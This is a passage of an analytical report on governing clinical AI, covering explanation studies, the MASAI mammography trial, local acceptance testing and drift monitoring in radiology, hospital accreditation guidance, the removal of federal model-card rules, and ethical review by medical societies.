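Incorrect AI advice can mislead specialists too. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports that dermatologists' accuracy rose by 3% with correct advice and fell by 7% with incorrect advice. In *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026), physicians trusted about half of the false diagnoses across all types of explanation, and heat maps led to the most wrong answers. But each physician saw only one false diagnosis per type, so the evidence for ranking the types is weak.

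Cited sources, which the AMA's delegates discussed in 2025 and 2026, have had better results so far. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 dermatology physicians answered questions before and after seeing a system's answer with its references. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones. All of them saw the references, so the experiment cannot show whether the answers alone would have helped as much.

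### Replies to Ghassemi

Defenders of explanations can accept that a heat map only approximates what a model did. They can argue that an approximation can still be useful, and that explanations should be judged by whether they help doctors make better decisions. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) cites research in which explanations improved the joint performance of people and AI, or reduced people's overreliance on AI.

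In some clinical experiments, explanations have improved clinicians' performance. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis*, dermatologists' balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 2.8 points higher with explanations than with predictions alone. The benefit was not linked to experience, according to a preprint of the study (2024). The type of explanation also matters. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites work by Prinster and colleagues, in which radiologists did better when an explanation pointed to features of the image in front of them than when it compared the image with typical examples. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, describes an experiment in which explanations helped clinicians both to accept correct recommendations and to reject incorrect ones, as the AMA council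 predicted.

Another reply is that even a poor explanation may help doctors decide when to overrule a program, since a validation study might show that it is right 90% of the time but not whether today's patient is in the other 10%. In the Michigan and Wuhan experiments, however, people overruled bad advice no more reliably, or less so, when they had reasons to examine. Even a truthful explanation can mislead, for example if a program accurately describes a shadow on the lung but misidentifies its cause. In a chest X-ray experiment, *Fool Me Once?* (2024), correct explanations led people to agree with wrong diagnoses.

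Ghassemi and colleagues criticised the methods available in 2021 but did not prove that better ones are impossible. Their warning against requiring explanations applies "in the absence of suitable explainability methods". There is still good reason to develop explanations and to use those that pass a test with the doctors who will see them. But this does not support a rule that unexplained products must be rare, whether or not the explanations other products offer have passed such a test. The FDA's draft guidance, which asks manufacturers to validate explanations, fits the evidence better than the AMA's policy.

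Explanations may also matter less than either side assumes. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a review, found that the correctness of the AI's advice and doctors' existing attitudes toward AI had more consistent effects than explanations did.

### The MASAI trial

The main evidence on the AMA's claim about trials comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), run in Sweden's public breast screening programme. As of early 2026, it was the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography reading to have reported results, according to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*.

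In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram, or breast X-ray. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) describes a trial that assigned 105,934 women in equal numbers to either this double reading or reading with AI. The AI was Transpara, a neural network from ScreenPoint Medical that gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists, according to Lund University, where the trial's leader works.

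*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes the first analysis, a safety check on 80,033 women. Radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.1 with standard reading. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance but showed that detection had not declined. In both groups, 1.5% of women had a false positive, meaning radiologists called them back and found no cancer.

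In the later analysis, detection rates were 6.4 versus 5.0 per 1,000, an increase of 29%, and the number of readings fell by 44%. Readings could hardly have fallen much further, since at least one radiologist still read every mammogram.

#### Interval cancers

Finding more cancers is not enough to show that screening has improved, because some of them might never have caused harm. Researchers therefore also count interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. These include cancers that the radiologists missed and cancers that grew quickly afterwards. Gommers, Hernstrom and colleagues (2026) reported them in *The Lancet* in January 2026, in the trial's final paper:

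| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial used a non-inferiority design to test whether AI-supported screening was worse than the old method by more than a margin fixed in advance, and found that it was not. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but that corresponds to about 82 women against 93, a difference that could easily be due to chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the following years. The figure applies only to interval cancers, and the trial did not establish a reduction in those.

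The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it needs careful reading. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers:

With AI: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%

If AI had found the extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from finding more cancers at screening.

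AI-supported reading found roughly 75 more cancers than double reading, but interval cancers fell by only about 11. AI may have found the other 60 or so earlier than a later screening would have, or they might never have caused the women any problems. Later screening rounds could help settle this. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the next round should find fewer in the women who had AI-supported reading.

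#### What professional bodies made of it

An expert panel of the European Cancer Prevention Organization calls the trial a milestone in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* and concludes that the results confirm a role for AI-supported reading in the future of screening. The panel notes that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. Screening is meant to catch small invasive cancers, but some of them grow so slowly that they never cause symptoms. The panel represents a cancer prevention body, not a society of breast radiologists. The trial's own paper, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), is more restrained, saying that the method "may be considered for implementation in clinical practice".

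### What a trial leaves open

MASAI supports the AMA's view that a trial can establish safety without a full explanation. Researchers could count the cancers in each group without knowing why the network gave a mammogram a 10. However, radiologists also saw marks on suspicious areas, which would probably count as explanations under the AMA's definition because a radiologist can interpret them and act on them. The trial therefore did not test a wholly unexplained product. No group saw scores without marks, so the trial cannot show whether the marks helped.

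*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study without random assignment. Dembrower and colleagues did not show the AI's results to the two radiologists while they read each mammogram. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement did better than conventional double reading.

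Trials are also expensive, largely because the outcomes that matter are rare. At MASAI's rates, a trial with 10,000 women in each group would have produced only about 16 interval cancers in one group and 18 in the other. By the usual formula, researchers would need nearly 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of showing that a fall from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 was real. The Swedish government, regional cancer centres and the Swedish Cancer Society funded MASAI. Few hospitals could fund a similar trial, and a developer that pays for its own loses some of the independence that medical societies ask for.

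The setting also limits the result. MASAI compared AI with two radiologists in one country's organised screening programme. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate. The trial did not test whether AI improves on a single radiologist's reading.

Products also change during long trials. In MASAI, researchers needed two years after the last mammograms to count interval cancers. The trial used version 1.7 of Transpara, and *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares it with version 2.1 on past examinations from Norway. The newer version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found by screening, against 87.1% for the older one. For interval cancers, the shares were nearly identical, at 44.5% and 45.0%. The newer version is probably at least as good, but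 using a score of 10 to decide who gets a second reading would no longer pick out the same women, and a hospital that installs this version is using a product that the trial did not test.

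## Local testing and monitoring in radiology departments and hospitals

A program that did well in a trial can still start to make mistakes when a hospital changes its equipment or settings. Dana Smetherman of the ACR told Radiology Business that a new make of CT scanner or a change in slice thickness from 5 mm to 3 mm can be enough to cause errors.

A CT scan is a stack of cross-sectional slices, each averaging the tissue across its thickness. A scan covering 150 mm of the head has 30 slices at 5 mm and 50 at 3 mm. The thinner slices show finer detail, but at the same radiation dose they are about 30% grainier because less radiation contributes to each one. Radiologists are used to both, but a program trained only on 5 mm slices might mistake the grain in 3 mm slices for small bleeds, or miss a bleed that looks different in them, without any warning that the slices had changed.

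Smetherman did not say how much such changes reduce accuracy. Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten (2026), in *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI*, cite studies in which imaging programs performed differently from one site or patient group to another. Their example of drift, a program that gets worse after a scanner's software upgrade, is hypothetical. A hospital therefore cannot look up how large the problem will be on its machines and has to measure it. Christoph Wald, who chaired the ACR's informatics commission, said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Radiologists look to vet AI tools* that hospitals must test even FDA-cleared products locally.

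### The ARCH-AI designation

The American College of Radiology (2024) announced a programme on 26 June 2024 to turn this advice into a routine. It recognises radiology departments that manage AI well as an "ACR Recognized Center for Healthcare-AI", or ARCH-AI. The American College of Radiology's *Site Attestation Information* lists what a department must have in place:

1. A governance group writes policies for evaluating, accepting, monitoring and retiring programs. It includes at least a clinical champion and a technical lead.
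2. The department keeps an inventory of the programs in clinical use, with details such as the version and the date of deployment. Cybersecurity or compliance staff check each program before it goes live.
3. To select a program, the department consults the ACR's product catalogue or does similar research. It records what the program is for and which scans go to it, and later checks whether the program is serving that purpose.
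4. Local experts test the program on local data before the department adopts it for the long term. The department also documents how it trains users.
5. The department monitors the program's performance and registers for the ACR's performance registry.

The inventory lets a department trace a fault. If a program starts missing collapsed lungs in March, the inventory may show that the company installed a new version on 1 March. It also helps the department refuse unsuitable uses. Coombs and colleagues describe doctors outside radiology pressing to use a program for something its maker never intended. The department can look up the intended use, then either refuse the request or test the new use as it would a new product.

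ARCH-AI relies on departments to attest that they meet its criteria. These don't specify a number of scans, a minimum sensitivity or an interval between checks, so a department could truthfully attest whether it had tried a program on 30 scans or 3,000. Coombs and colleagues say the criteria are "intentionally not prescriptive" so that each organisation can adapt them. They offer no evidence that recognised departments catch more failures than others, and two of the three authors work for the ACR.

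### Choosing a product

The American College of Radiology's AI Central is a searchable catalogue of FDA-cleared imaging products. The college recently added an error calculator, which predicts how a product will perform given how common the disease is among a department's own patients.

According to Coombs and colleagues, the disease is often rarer at the hospital than in the study behind the FDA clearance. A department can use the calculator before signing a contract to see how much this lowers the positive predictive value, but it cannot show whether the program also misses more cases on the department's own scanner.

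### An acceptance test with 1,000 X-rays

Suppose an emergency department wants to test a program that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its governance group decides beforehand that the program must catch at least 80% of collapsed lungs and wrongly flag no more than 12% of the other X-rays. The department then runs the program on 1,000 consecutive X-rays from last winter. Two radiologists read each X-ray without seeing the program's output, and a third settles any disagreement. (All the figures are invented.)

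| | Collapsed lung | No collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|
| Program flags the X-ray | 17 | 88 |
| Program does not flag it | 3 | 892 |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

The program catches 17 of 20 collapsed lungs, a sensitivity of 85%, and wrongly flags 9% of the other X-rays, so it passes on both measures. The sensitivity figure is less reliable because the test included only 20 collapsed lungs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 64% to 95%, compared with 7% to 11% for the false flags. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated tests. The program's true sensitivity could therefore be higher than a developer's claim of 90%, or low enough that it misses a third of cases.

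A program that really catches only 70% would still pass this test about one time in four. A larger sample reduces the uncertainty, but slowly:

| Collapsed lungs in the test | Caught by the program | 95% interval for sensitivity | X-rays needed if 2% show a collapsed lung |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 70% to 97% | 1,000 |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 2,500 |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 94% | 5,000 |
| 200 | 180 | 85% to 93% | 10,000 |

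A hospital that takes 100 chest X-rays a day would collect 10,000 in 100 days. A small hospital that takes 20 a day would need 500 days, and the company might have replaced the program by then.

The department could save time by searching old reports for 200 collapsed lungs. However, the sample would leave out the cases that radiologists missed, including some of the hardest ones. It would also contain far more collapsed lungs than a normal week does, so the department would have to calculate the positive predictive value using the local prevalence.

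Comparing scanners is even harder. Suppose that, of the 20 collapsed lungs, the program caught 11 of the 12 from an older X-ray machine (92%) and six of the eight from a newer one (75%). Chance alone would put the newer machine at least this far behind about one time in three, so the gap would be weak evidence of the problem Smetherman described. Testing for bias is difficult for the same reason. If one ethnic group makes up a tenth of the patients, 1,000 X-rays will include about two collapsed lungs from that group, and the department would need 25,000 X-rays to get 50.

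A small test is still worth doing because it detects large failures. If the program had caught only eight of the 20, the top of the interval would have been 61%, and the department could have rejected it with confidence. Ruling out a moderate shortfall takes more cases, which the department can collect once the program is in use. At 1,000 X-rays a month, the department would see about 240 collapsed lungs in a year.

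### Monitoring with the ACR's registry

The ACR's registry, Assess-AI, collects such results from many hospitals. According to Coombs and colleagues, it works as follows:

1. Software at the hospital removes patients' identities and sends the registry the program's output, the radiologist's report and details such as the scanner and its software version.
2. A language model reads the report and extracts the radiologist's finding, for instance that there was a collapsed lung.
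3. The registry compares this finding with the program's output and calculates how often the two agree.
4. The hospital sees the rate of agreement over time and by scanner, next to the rates at other hospitals.
5. Where the two disagree, a reviewer at the hospital can open the scan and find out why.

The American College of Radiology (ACR, 2026) lists twelve uses that the registry supports, including those for collapsed lungs, bleeding in the brain and neck fractures. ARCH-AI requires departments to register, so the ACR in effect makes its own service a condition of its award.

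The radiologist's report is a convenient but imperfect standard. If the radiologist and the program both miss a small collapse, the registry counts this as agreement. Radiologists may also have seen the program's flag before writing the report, in which case agreement partly reflects the program's influence. Experiments have found that wrong advice sways some doctors.

The overall rate of agreement can also hide a serious fault. Suppose a program with a sensitivity and specificity of 90% reads 1,000 X-rays, of which 20 show a collapsed lung. If the radiologists are always right, the program agrees with them on 900 X-rays. If a new scanner then reduces the program's sensitivity to 60%, the program catches 12 collapsed lungs instead of 18, but it still agrees with the radiologists on 894 X-rays. The drop in agreement, from 90.0% to 89.4%, is smaller than the normal variation from month to month.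 A department should therefore separately track the X-rays on which radiologists report a collapsed lung.

The ACR says its guidance helps departments "define stop rules", which determine when to switch a program off. But the monitoring clauses of the ARCH-AI criteria contain no such rule, so each department has to write its own. For example, a department could suspend a program that misses seven or more in a batch of 20 reported collapsed lungs. A program that catches 90% of collapsed lungs would trigger this rule in about one batch in 400, and one that catches 60% would trigger it in three batches out of four.

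Doctors can also review cases together. Gold (2026), in *Medical Staff Oversight of Hospital Augmented Intelligence*, proposed that the AMA recommend regular physician-led meetings, perhaps weekly or monthly, to review the outcomes of all patients whose care involved AI recommendations. A hospital that runs one program on every chest X-ray could have 1,000 such patients a month. A meeting could realistically cover the cases where the doctor and the program disagreed, plus a random sample of the rest.

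### The 2026 practice parameter

In January 2024, five radiology societies representing radiologists in the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand issued a joint statement on developing, buying, implementing and monitoring AI tools. It covered what buyers should consider before introducing a tool and suggested ways to monitor its stability and safety afterwards.

The ACR's Council went further at its 2026 annual meeting, when it approved the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). ACR practice parameters take effect on 1 October of the year in which the Council approves them, so this one is now in force. It covers the same stages as ARCH-AI but is more demanding in several places:

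- The department should agree on what counts as acceptable performance before the test begins, and fit those measures to the relevant groups of patients and types of scan.
- The inventory should include the results of the acceptance test and of later monitoring.
- Manufacturers should notify customers before they deploy a new version.
- Programs that the FDA does not regulate, including generative AI, need additional oversight.

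Setting the pass mark before testing matters because a department that has already seen a sensitivity of 72% can easily persuade itself that 70% is enough. The parameter does not specify a pass mark or the number of scans to use.

The parameter also says that members of the governance group should be impartial and that the clinical champion, who asks for a new program, should not be a member. The ARCH-AI criteria, however, say the group should include one. A department can probably satisfy both by having a program's champion step aside when the group discusses that program, since the parameter allows the group's membership to change from case to case. But the ACR should make the two documents consistent.

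The parameter's preamble calls it an educational tool and warns against using it in court to set the standard of care. The preamble cites a 2013 Iowa case in which the state's supreme court declined to treat another ACR standard as a national rule. It also cites an Arizona case in which one judge wrote that specialty guidelines can help a court decide what care a doctor owed. A lawyer could therefore still ask a department why it skipped the local test that its profession recommends.

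The ACR's position on liability is less favourable to doctors than the AMA's. The AMA wants developers of autonomous systems to accept liability for failures. The ACR's parameter, which mainly covers programs that a doctor oversees, says practices and their doctors "ultimately bear responsibility and liability" for the care.

### What clinical laboratories already do

Hospital laboratories have long experience with this kind of testing. Before offering a new blood test, a laboratory must define the test's purpose, measure its performance and document its limits. It then keeps checking the results for as long as the test is in use. In 2026 the Association for Diagnostics and Laboratory Medicine (ADLM) proposed that hospitals treat clinical AI the same way. Its proposal, *Artificial intelligence in laboratory medicine*, calls for independent evaluation of every system before use, whether a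 company or the hospital built it.

The ADLM distinguishes verification, which checks that a system meets its stated specifications, from validation, which checks that it is good enough for its clinical purpose. An X-ray program that catches 90% of collapsed lungs, as its developer promised, passes verification. It could still fail validation if its flags arrive after doctors have treated the patient.

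The ADLM also points to a source of drift that radiologists may overlook. Many clinical programs use laboratory results, and laboratories measure the same substance with different methods. If a hospital replaces its lactate analyser with one that gives slightly higher readings, a sepsis alarm that uses lactate may generate more alerts, even though neither the patients nor the software has changed. Whoever monitors the alarm may not know when the laboratory switched analysers.

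The ADLM's most distinctive proposal is external quality assessment, modelled on the proficiency testing of laboratories. An outside body sends many laboratories the same samples without telling them the correct values, then compares their results. For AI, the outside body could send each hospital a set of X-rays that no developer has seen and whose diagnoses have been confirmed.

This would give a small hospital access to far more cases of collapsed lung than it could collect itself, but it would test less than the laboratory version does. A blood sample passes through the laboratory's own analyser, so the test covers the whole process, whereas an X-ray from elsewhere bypasses the hospital's own machine. If every hospital runs the same version of a program with the same settings, they should get nearly the same answers, and the exercise would mainly reveal outdated versions and faulty installations.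 It would not detect a change in slice thickness, so hospitals would still need to check their own scans.

The ADLM has a stake in this, since it wants laboratories to play a central role in governing AI and insurers to pay for that work. Its argument about payment is still sound. If insurers pay for a program's output but not for testing and monitoring it, a hospital saves money by skipping the testing.

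### The Joint Commission's guidance for whole hospitals

AI programs that warn of sepsis or advise on drugs affect many departments, so a radiology programme cannot cover them. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of American hospitals, issued guidance with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes companies. *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, by Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen, summarises the recommendations. Hospitals should set up a governance committee with members from several disciplines, validate programs on local patients and workflows before use, and monitor them for drift and bias afterwards. They should monitor a program more often if it affects care more directly.

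The guidance also asks hospitals to report safety problems confidentially to independent organisations, which could reveal faults that no single hospital would notice. If a program fails dangerously in one patient in 50,000, a hospital might see one case in several years and attribute it to chance, while an organisation that receives reports from 200 hospitals would soon see a pattern.

Hospitals can ignore the guidance without losing their accreditation, which they need to bill insurers. The Joint Commission could make the guidance close to compulsory by adding it to its accreditation standards, but had not done so as of January 2026. For now, Palmieri and colleagues expect the guidance to matter mainly in lawsuits, as evidence of what counts as reasonable care. A doctor could argue that, under the guidance, the hospital was responsible for testing the program. A hospital that could not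 afford to test would be in a difficult position, although courts may take its resources into account.

The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification for responsible AI use in June 2026 (Digital Health Insights, *Joint Commission launches responsible AI use certification*, 2026). CHAI published detailed playbooks to go with it. The law firm Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026) notes that the certification assesses an organisation's governance and does not certify individual AI products. A certified hospital may therefore use an inaccurate AI product, at least until its own monitoring detects the fault.

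### How many hospitals test, and which cannot

The best figures come from a 2025 survey analysis by Nong and colleagues, which Palmieri and colleagues cite. Of the hospitals that used AI, 61% had tested it for accuracy on their own data, and only 44% had tested it for bias. These figures predate the Joint Commission's guidance, and the percentages may have risen since. They also don't measure how well hospitals tested, because a hospital that tried a program on 50 patients could count as having tested it.

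The lower figure for bias is not surprising, because a hospital with barely enough cases to estimate a program's sensitivity for all its patients is unlikely to have enough to estimate it for a subgroup that makes up a tenth of them.

Palmieri and colleagues expect small hospitals to have the most trouble. Nearly two-thirds of American hospitals have fewer than 100 beds, and many of these are in rural areas with little money. They tend to buy ready-made products and trust the vendor's assurances, and they may lack the expertise and budget for an independent bias audit. Palmieri and colleagues conclude that for many hospitals the guidance "may be aspirational".

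Under the AMA's 2024 policy, practices and institutions should not use AI that introduces risks "beyond their capabilities to mitigate". Taken literally, this would prevent many small hospitals from using the riskier programs, including some that might help most where specialists are scarce. For example, a rural hospital with no radiologist on duty at night has more to gain than a teaching hospital from a program that flags collapsed lungs.

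### Shared testing laboratories

Palmieri and colleagues question whether thousands of hospitals should each repeat the same work. They point out that state agencies license doctors, so hospitals do not examine every new doctor's competence from scratch. No agency does the equivalent for AI. CHAI has proposed a network of private "assurance laboratories" that would test programs so that hospitals could rely on the results.

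A central laboratory could solve the problem of sample size by pooling X-rays from dozens of hospitals. It could then test a program on thousands of cases of collapsed lung and report the results separately for each make of machine and each large group of patients. Hospitals would still need some local testing. Epic's sepsis model, for example, needed very different thresholds at different health systems, and a central laboratory could not have told another hospital which one to use. But a hospital that already had good evidence of a program's general accuracy would need only a small local test to set the threshold and rule out gross failures.

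The objections concern who would run the laboratories and who would pay for them. The Biden administration favoured the idea, but the Trump administration opposes it. Critics fear that a private coalition with many industry members could entrench the dominant vendors and act as an unofficial regulator. For instance, large companies could help design tests that suit their own products, or afford fees that a start-up could not. Letting developers choose and pay the laboratory also creates a conflict of interest, because a laboratory that fails many products may lose customers to a more lenient competitor.

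Rules could reduce these risks. Hospitals or insurers could pay the fees, an outside body could assign products to laboratories, and laboratories could publish every result, including failures. Testing would still be expensive, as would a public alternative, because the FDA would need a much larger budget to cover all clinical AI and companies would have to spend heavily to meet its evidence requirements. Palmieri and colleagues suggest that the health system might still save money if hospitals no longer duplicated each other's tests. This is plausible, but they give no estimate of the saving to support it.

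### The AMA's questions for vendors

A hospital that cannot run a large test can at least question the company. The American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025), updated in February 2026, helps doctors do this without technical training. The AMA developed it with physicians from a group of 21 specialty societies. The guide has five parts, which a department considering the X-ray program could apply as follows:

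| Part of the guide | A question about the X-ray program | A warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical use and user | Is it meant for emergency doctors or only for radiologists? | The intended use is vague or has no exclusions |
| Training and validation data | Did the data include patients and hospitals like ours? | The company says "validated" without explaining how |
| Risks and mitigation | When does it tend to fail? | The company claims no bias but has no results by patient group |
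| Effectiveness and performance | Has anyone tested it in real use? | The company advertises a single figure, such as accuracy |
| Workflow and monitoring | Who checks for drift, the company or the hospital? | The company has no plan for announcing updates |

The question about drift may be the most useful, because if nobody asks it, the hospital and the company may each assume that the other is checking for it. The guide sets no pass marks and leaves doctors to decide how much risk suits their practice, but it recognises that the right balance depends on the use. In an emergency department, for example, more false alarms may be acceptable if the program misses fewer critical cases.

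According to the guide, the most common type of radiology AI program in the American market only moves urgent scans up the queue or sends alerts, and by definition does not mark its findings on the image. A radiologist who receives an alert does not see which part of the scan prompted it. This conflicts with the AMA's 2025 policy on explainability, under which unexplained programs should be rare exceptions. Local testing suits these programs well because a department can compare the alerts with its radiologists' findings without knowing what prompted each alert.

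### The end of the federal disclosure rule

The AMA's guide centres on the "model card", a standard summary of a program's purpose, data, performance and risks. Since January 2025 a federal rule has required something similar for predictive tools in certified health record software. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) explains that developers had to make 31 "source attributes" available to users, including who built and funded the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performed and how the developer would monitor it. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks.

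On 26 October 2026 the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services, finalised HTI-5, a regulation that removes both requirements. The existing rule applies until HTI-5 takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review for Congress. ONC had proposed to drop 34 of the 60 criteria for certifying health record software. The final version drops only 14 but still abolishes the model cards.

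ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards while treating patients, that the burden of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. The department expects the whole regulation to save $1.55 billion. A large majority of commenters on the model cards opposed their removal. Some replied that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and monitor software, rather than doctors at the bedside.

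The commenters have the better argument. A doctor seeing a patient has no time to read about training data, but a governance group deciding whether to buy a sepsis alarm does, and it may have no other source for the information. The FDA cannot fill the whole gap, because much decision support falls outside its review. The conditions for avoiding that review still give developers some reason to disclose information, but they leave out some items on the model card, such as who funded the tool.

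Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every update. A large health system can insist on this, but a 60-bed hospital has much less bargaining power and is also among the least able to test the program itself. Medical societies could help by publishing a standard contract clause for small hospitals.

Hospitals should also record how often their staff overrule a program. Nonalgorithmic illustrates the value of such records with a Medicare pilot that uses AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. The public learned this only because Medicare had recorded both decisions and the Electronic Frontier Foundation,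 a digital rights group, sued to obtain the records.

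## Ethical review: what societies ask for and who carries it out

Ethical review addresses whether patients should be told about an AI program or allowed to refuse it, which local tests of how well the program works do not settle. Medical societies use the term for three things: approval by a research ethics committee, assessment by the hospital's own AI committee, and principles for each doctor to apply.

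| | Research ethics committee | Hospital's AI committee | Principles for doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Before research on patients or their identifiable records | When the hospital's policy calls for it | Whenever a doctor uses AI |
| Who decides | A panel that includes outsiders | Mostly the hospital's own staff | The doctor |
| What it can stop | The study | The purchase or use of a system | The doctor's own reliance on the output |
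| Force | Law, or a condition of research funding | Hospital policy | Professional ethics, unless a licensing body enforces them |

Research ethics committees are the most independent reviewers. In the United States, where they are called institutional review boards, federal rules require at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. Members may not vote on their own projects.

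No comparable rules apply to hospital AI committees, such as the governance groups the ACR asks radiology departments to set up. HealthLeaders' *New AMA guidance AI adoption and governance essential CMOs here's why* describes three groups at Providence, an American health system: a workgroup on AI guardrails led by the chief data officer, a data protection committee led by the head of information security, and a data ethics council led by the chief ethicist. Ethics has its own council, but all three leaders work for the organisation that wants to use the software.

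### What three societies ask for

The World Medical Association (WMA, 2025), a federation of national medical associations, makes the broadest demand. Before clinical use, a system must undergo "rigorous ethical and health equity impact assessments" adapted to the hospital and its patients. The WMA also wants real-world validation before widespread adoption and continuous monitoring afterwards. But it does not specify who should carry out the assessments or what result should keep a system out of use.

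The WMA's rules on data are more specific. They require "separate ethical review and consent" for further uses of data about doctors, such as their keystrokes or prescribing patterns, and the same safeguards for patient data. A hospital would therefore need a review to give a company its X-rays for commercial purposes. Research must comply with the WMA's Declaration of Helsinki, which requires a research ethics committee to approve a study before it begins.

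The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, assigns most of the work of ethical review to institutions. Its *Deployment of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024) calls for certification that covers issues including bias, privacy and explainability. CPME also wants competent people to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments, which examine how a system could affect rights such as privacy and equal treatment. In a hospital, it says, these assessments should be the job of management, not individual doctors.

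The EU's AI Act requires such an assessment from public bodies and private providers of public services, but only for listed uses, which include sorting emergency patients by urgency. Mammography software is not on the list and is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a hospital does not have to assess it under this requirement.

The American College of Physicians (ACP, 2026), the largest American specialty society with 163,000 members, addresses the individual doctor. Its ethics committee wrote the position paper, which appeared in *Annals of Internal Medicine* at the end of August 2026. A month later the ACP, the AMA and four other societies issued a joint *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026). The ACP's paper notes that 200 sets of AI ethics guidelines already exist, according to RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on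 the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026), but that few help a doctor with a particular patient. It offers three "guideposts":

- Relationality means that AI should support the relationship between doctor and patient. (The word is so unfamiliar that the ACP's own press release printed it as "Rationality".)
- Self-governance means that doctors keep their independent judgement when software gives them advice.
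- Competence means that doctors learn to use AI well and fairly, and keep the skills they would need without it.

The ACP treats doctors' loss of skills as an ethical matter because patients suffer when a program makes a mistake that the doctor can no longer recognise. epocrates' *ACP issues ethics guidance for AI at point of care* (2026) reports that the ACP also considers local governance essential, since the FDA reviews only part of clinical AI. According to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026), which summarises the ACP's paper, that governance should cover a project's whole life cycle, be stricter where the clinical risk is higher, and include patients in decisions about fairness.

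| | WMA | CPME | ACP |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to check | Ethical effects, health equity and performance | Bias, privacy, explainability and effects on rights | Effects on the relationship with patients, doctors' judgement and skills, and bias |
| Who checks | Not specified | Certifiers and hospital management | Doctors, together with their hospitals |
| Before use | Impact assessments and validation | Certification and a rights assessment | Local governance |
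| After use | Monitoring, especially of underrepresented groups | National and European monitoring | Local governance |
| Who answers for failures | Everyone involved, in proportion to their role | The hospital, possibly with the developer | The doctor remains responsible for the care |

The CPME and the ACP differ most over the doctor's role in finding bias. The ACP expects doctors to look for it in coordination with hospitals and health systems, while the CPME writes that individual users often cannot detect it. The CPME is right, because a doctor who sees a handful of collapsed lungs a year has too few cases to notice that a program misses more of them in older patients. The hospital has to count the missed cases, although doctors can report suspicious ones and act on the results.

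### Brazil's rules for doctors, and India's for researchers

None of these three societies can suspend a doctor or switch off a program. Brazil's Federal Council of Medicine (CFM, 2026) has more power because it regulates the profession. Its resolution on AI took effect in August 2026. The resolution also covers systems that were already in use, as AMB's *Inteligência Artificial na Medicina* (2026) points out. Doctors who break its rules face ethical sanctions, which under Brazilian law range from a confidential warning to loss of their licence.

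Brazilian hospitals must assess an AI system's risk before using it. Hospitals that adopt their own AI systems must also create a commission for AI and telemedicine, led by doctors and answerable to the technical director. Hospitals must break down results by patient group. If they find unfair bias, they must immediately adjust the model, retrain it or restrict its use. If the bias is serious and they cannot correct it, they must stop using the model.

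The resolution names four levels of risk but defines only low, medium and high, not "unacceptable". Its clause on stopping a biased system cites a paragraph that does not exist. Machado Meyer's *CFM regulates the use of artificial intelligence in medical applications*, a law firm's summary, calls the council's authority over the development and governance of AI "questionable". The council's authority over doctors is much clearer, so the penalties may fall on them even when the hospital chose the software.

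Even this resolution does not require a research ethics committee to approve ordinary clinical use. It mentions Brazil's national research ethics commission only as one of the bodies that may see audit reports, and only when research is involved.

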